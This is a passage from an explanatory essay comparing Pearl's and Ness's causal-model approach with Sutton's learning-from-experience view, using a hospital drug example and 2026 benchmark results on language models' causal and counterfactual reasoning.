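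People also choose which alternatives to imagine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes earlier work in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested that people prefer "downhill" changes, which remove something unlikely from the story, over changes that add something unlikely. After an accident on an unfamiliar road, for example, a driver may think "if only I had gone the usual way". Ness's program answers whatever question the user gives it, but an agent reasoning by itself would also have to decide which questions to ask. Kahneman's work suggests it could start by undoing whatever was abnormal.

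### Methods and goals

Sutton thought researchers were arguing about methods before they had agreed on a goal. He said that textbooks often define AI as getting machines to do what people do, and that the dispute between neural networks and symbols is "about how you achieve something, as if we understood already what it is". He called reinforcement learning "the first computational theory of intelligence", meaning, in Marr's sense, an account of what an intelligent system is trying to do and why. In reinforcement learning, the goal is to maximise a reward signal. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that to do this, the agent must compute a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a value function (an estimate of future reward) and a generative model (which predicts how the world will behave). He acknowledged that other theories might be worth exploring.

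Ness's talk, as Ray reports it, is open to Sutton's complaint because it recommends a method. Pearl comes closer to stating a goal, since his three levels specify which questions a system must be able to answer. But a causal model could be the generative model on Sutton's list, so it does not have to compete with reinforcement learning.

An agent can learn some causal facts without being given such a model, because its own actions are interventions. If it gave the drug to patients at random, it would in effect be running the randomised trial. Pearl adds that causal tools can help evaluate a policy that includes actions the agent never tried in training.

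Counterfactuals are less obviously useful to such an agent. Anna has already recovered, and nothing we learn about her case changes the reward. Treating everyone produces a 70% recovery rate whether there was a 21% or a 64% chance that she needed the drug.

The two cases do differ, however, in how much the agent could improve. If the drug never harms anyone, no policy can beat 70%. In the other case, every patient recovers either with the drug or without it, so all of them would recover if the agent could tell which ones need the drug. An agent that knew which case was true would know whether a test to identify those patients was worth looking for, so here a counterfactual helps to maximise reward.

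Ness and Sutton would probably disagree more about where the model should come from. Ness expects people who know the subject to write it. Sutton argues against building human knowledge into machines in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Boucher listed as Sutton's recommended reading for the event.

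## Whether causal knowledge must be built in or can be learned

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) uses the history of AI to argue against writing the model by hand. He thinks the same sequence has repeated for seventy years. Researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened twenty years later in Go, where the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that searched for edges and simple shapes. Sutton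 concludes that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than what people have already discovered.

Pearl and Ness rely instead on a mathematical result. Both accounts of Anna's hospital fit the same table, so more computation can't determine which is correct, and someone has to supply the information that distinguishes them.

Pearl's and Sutton's arguments conflict less than they seem to. A chess program is given the rules and can try any move to see what follows, so it doesn't need to infer the effect of an action from records of other people's choices. Recognising speech and labelling pictures are prediction tasks, which belong to the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy. Pearl's argument therefore doesn't cover any of Sutton's examples. It also doesn't rule out the agents Sutton favours, which can run their own experiments.

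Counterfactuals are harder to fit into Sutton's view. In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that an agent's knowledge consists of statements about its own stream of experience, which it can test against that stream. No later experience can confirm that Anna would have stayed ill without the drug. Sutton might answer that an agent can manage without such statements, but a court deciding on damages needs them and would have to rely on an assumption that experience doesn't provide.

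### Learning causes from text

Unlike the hospital's table, the text a large language model learns from contains people's statements about what causes what, along with trial reports, repair manuals and accident inquiries. A doctor's note that staff recorded severity on admission would show which reading of the table is right, and a published trial would give the 70% and 55% recovery rates directly. A model can learn all this without anyone giving it a causal diagram.

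Pearl accepted in an interview with Amstat News (2023) that one can learn a lot of causal information from books, though he still thought people were different, because they are born with a causal template that they keep updating. A forum post, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, quotes him saying in the same interview that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made him reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. He had not considered that the training text "would itself contain causal information".

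The proof still holds, since it concerns data that record only what occurred together. Pearl was wrong to apply it to models trained on text. Wu and Yu take a similar view in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* (2025). They think models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that structural causal models still have theoretical value and it still makes sense to give an agent an engine for causal inference.

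Language models are an awkward case for Sutton too. When Patel asked about them, Sutton agreed that they use massive computation but added that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for such a system. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but always had been in practice, perhaps because researchers get locked into it.

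Pearl's more recent view seems close to this, though the evidence is second-hand. The blog post *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) quotes a tweet that paraphrases him as saying that hospital data never reach the language models, which are trained on doctors' interpretations instead. Sutton likewise told Patel that the models mimic people, and that people are the ones who have a model of the world. If both are right, the success of language models doesn't settle the 2020 dispute, because a general method did the learning but people had already worked out much of the causal knowledge in the text.

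*Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt, arguing that developers train models only on factual data, so the models learn only the factual half of each comparison. This seems too strong, since people often write "if only" sentences, though these contain the writer's opinion about the alternative, never an observation of it.

A model that has read about a drug may correctly predict its effect without reasoning. To check whether it can also reason, a test has to use a system that nobody has written about. Early results on such tests were poor. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) reports that seventeen models did little better than guessing when they had to judge, from a list of stated correlations, whether one variable caused another. Further training helped on questions like those in the training set, but not on unfamiliar ones.

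### Tests of current models

Three studies from 2026 show how results depend on what a model has to work out for itself.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six models on questions that stay close to the familiar world, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. They collected 220 questions from sources including the *xkcd What If* site and alternate history forums. The questions have no single right answer, so they had another model, GPT-5.4, grade the explanations. It broke each answer into a chain of causes and effects, checked whether the text supported every link, and scored the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the other four models scored between 52 and 56.

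These scores measure how coherent and complete an explanation is, so a well-argued but false account of a world without smartphones could score well. The winner, GPT-5.5, may also have benefited because the grader comes from the same company.

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) gave each AI model a structural causal model written as Python code, with up to ten variables, and asked questions about interventions and counterfactuals whose answers a computer could check. One set of programs had variables with meaningless names such as "mevu", and the other had medical variables. One medical rule returns "no infection" if the exposure is "none", which a reader could guess without looking at the code. Each set had 6,000 questions, and a model had to get every requested value right.

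GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on the meaningless programs and 60.9% on the medical ones. The gap doesn't measure how much recalled knowledge helped, because the two sets contain different systems and the medical ones may be easier. The score on the meaningless programs is better evidence of reasoning, because no knowledge of the world from its training could help GPT-5.5 with "mevu".

GPT-5.5 scored almost as well on counterfactuals as on interventions, with 44.4% against 45.0% on the meaningless programs. This fits Pearl's hierarchy, in which counterfactuals, the top level, require more information about the mechanism. Here the code supplied that information, so the model only had to calculate the answer. The marking was also lenient, because when several noise values fitted the evidence, the authors accepted any counterfactual outcome consistent with one of them.

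The length of the calculation mattered more. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, answered 88% of counterfactuals correctly when the program had one variable, but only 5% when it had ten. The answer key came from running the code, so a language model that could run it too would have little need to work through the steps itself. This is a good argument for Ness's approach of leaving the calculation to a program.

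Training also helped. Astorga and colleagues had an even smaller model practise on meaningless programs, then trained it further on only its correct solutions. Its score rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new programs of the same kind, and from 18.3% to 31.1% on the medical programs, which it had never practised on. The practice programs were much like those Ness recommended in 2020, but here they were used to train a neural network. Astorga and colleagues caution that the improvement doesn't guarantee that the model has learned to follow mechanisms in general.

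In the third study, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the models had to discover the mechanism themselves. The study simulated failing systems such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards. Output had fallen, and a model had 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. The controls had realistic names and units but randomly assigned causal roles, so knowledge of real greenhouses was an unreliable guide. To pass, a model had to achieve at least 90% of the improvement from the best known remedy and give a mostly correct account of the cause.

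GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of 54 systems on average over three runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. Results varied a good deal between runs, and Sol's ranged from 22% to 43%. The table shows how far four of the models got in their first run, as a percentage of the systems.

| Model | Tested a control that acts on the cause | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a remedy that works | Passed |
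|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models usually found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the remedy needed. Some failures were due to poor note-keeping. Models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, and when Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which a treatment helped one group and harmed another. These systems resemble the case of Anna's drug, which helps many patients and hurts many others, though they also had a second fault to fix.

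Models did much better when the question specified what to compare. In a separate part of the study, they could request data and experiments to answer questions such as whether one named variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% right with at least one way of organising their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at this, although it repaired almost nothing. As of October 2026, then, the strongest models could usually answer a well-posed question about an intervention in an unfamiliar system, but they were unreliable at deciding which questions to ask.

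A simple procedure with no knowledge of the subject found remedies almost as often as the best model. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them in experiments. Ignoring explanations, which it handled badly, the procedure fixed 51% of the systems, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The result favours Sutton's view that an agent should try things and see what works. However, the designers had already listed the controls and signals, so neither the procedure nor the models had to decide which variables mattered. The random roles also removed the main advantage of having read about greenhouses, which would probably narrow the search in a real one.

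None of these tests requires a model to discover an unfamiliar mechanism and then answer a counterfactual about a particular case. Chen and colleagues hide the mechanism but ask about interventions. Astorga and colleagues do ask about counterfactuals, but they provide the equations.

### Ness after 2020

Ness published a textbook, *Causal AI*, in March 2025. He wanted to separate the causal assumptions in an analysis from the statistics and computing, which software can largely handle. He explained the idea in a July 2025 SuperDataScience podcast interview, *Causal AI, with Dr. Robert Usazuwa Ness*. He said a causal model is not a "free lunch", because the user has to supply assumptions about how the data arose and can then "simulate what would happen if those assumptions were true".

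Ness responds to the argument from computation by agreeing that deep learning can solve many problems by brute force if it has enough data. He suggests looking for the questions that neither more data nor a better network can answer. Analysts can identify some of these using the theory of causal inference, and to answer them they need further assumptions or measurements of additional variables.

Language models have changed his view of where the assumptions can come from. In 2019 he and his co-authors took them from biologists' models of the cell. By 2025 he was describing a language model as "a kind of causal knowledge base" that can combine what many papers report about, say, a protein and a disease. It can also propose a causal diagram, write the code for the analysis and correct its own bugs. The last chapter of his book covers this use, and Manning's *Causality and large language models*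 lists building a causal language model among its other topics.

He also gave an example of how this can go wrong. A streaming service promotes a show, a customer watches it, and the service wants to know whether the customer would have watched it anyway. As in Anna's case, the quantity to estimate is the probability of necessity. The language model translated the question into the correct notation, but when Ness asked how to estimate the quantity from data, it gave a formula that is valid only under strong assumptions and left those assumptions out. Ness doesn't name them, though monotonicity, which fixes Anna's chance at 21%, is a likely candidate. He thought the answer would have got a user into trouble.

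Probabilistic programming is less central to his account than it was in 2020, when he called it "key". He still recommends Pyro for images and other complex data, or when the causal model needs neural networks. For ordinary tabular data, he would use DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference. In his usual workflow, the user starts with a question and a causal diagram, then checks whether the diagram and the available data are enough to answer the question. The user only then chooses a statistical method and tests how sensitive the result is to the assumptions.

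Ness currently studies how much of a mechanism a neural network can learn with the right kind of help. According to Microsoft Research, he studies the causal assumptions and built-in preferences that AI systems need to reason about interventions and counterfactuals. His work includes world models, which generate what happens next in an environment. One project, Multiverse Mechanica, is a testbed for learning the mechanics of games from counterfactual worlds. In the interview, Ness said he wanted a model that learns how Minecraft works instead of just producing convincing pictures of it. Such a model might create situations that were not in its training data, or combine the mechanics of two games.

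This is a compromise between the positions of 2020. People choose the form of the model and the training task, and the network learns the details. In Ness's earlier work, the biologist had to specify the reactions and rates. Games also avoid the fundamental problem of causal inference, since a computer can replay the same moment with one thing changed. Ness and his colleagues had used matching random seeds to do the same with simulated cells. A hospital cannot replay Anna's illness, so a method that works in Minecraft may not work in her case.

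### What the tools can do

Part of the programme Ness described in 2016 and 2020 is now available in ordinary software. In the interview he pointed out that PyMC, a widely used library for Bayesian statistics, had added a do operator. ChiRho, an extension of Pyro, also has commands for counterfactuals. But Ness said he wrote the book partly because practitioners were still not connecting causal diagrams with probabilistic models, so the software seems to have spread faster than the practice of using it for this purpose.

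A do operator edits whatever model it is given, so whether it shows a benefit or a harm for Anna's hospital depends on which model the user wrote.

Ness was probably too optimistic about causes that nobody measured. He said that older probabilistic models dealt badly with these hidden variables but that this is "no longer an issue". That is fair as far as computing goes, because Pyro can include severity as an unrecorded variable and estimate it for each patient. However, if the hospital had never recorded severity, its records could fit either a harmful drug or a helpful drug given to sicker patients, and estimating severity would not show which was true.

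Bayesian methods can at least make the uncertainty visible. Let h be the share of patients who would recover only without the drug. In the randomised trial, 70% recovered with the drug and 55% without it, so the share who recover only with the drug must be 15% + h. The chance that Anna needed it is then

(0.15 + h) / 0.70

The trial results are consistent with any h from 0 to 0.30, which gives the range of 21% to 64%. A programmer who treats all these values of h as equally likely will get 43% on average. A trial with a million patients would measure the two recovery rates more precisely, but it would not change the average or narrow the range, because the results contain no information about h.
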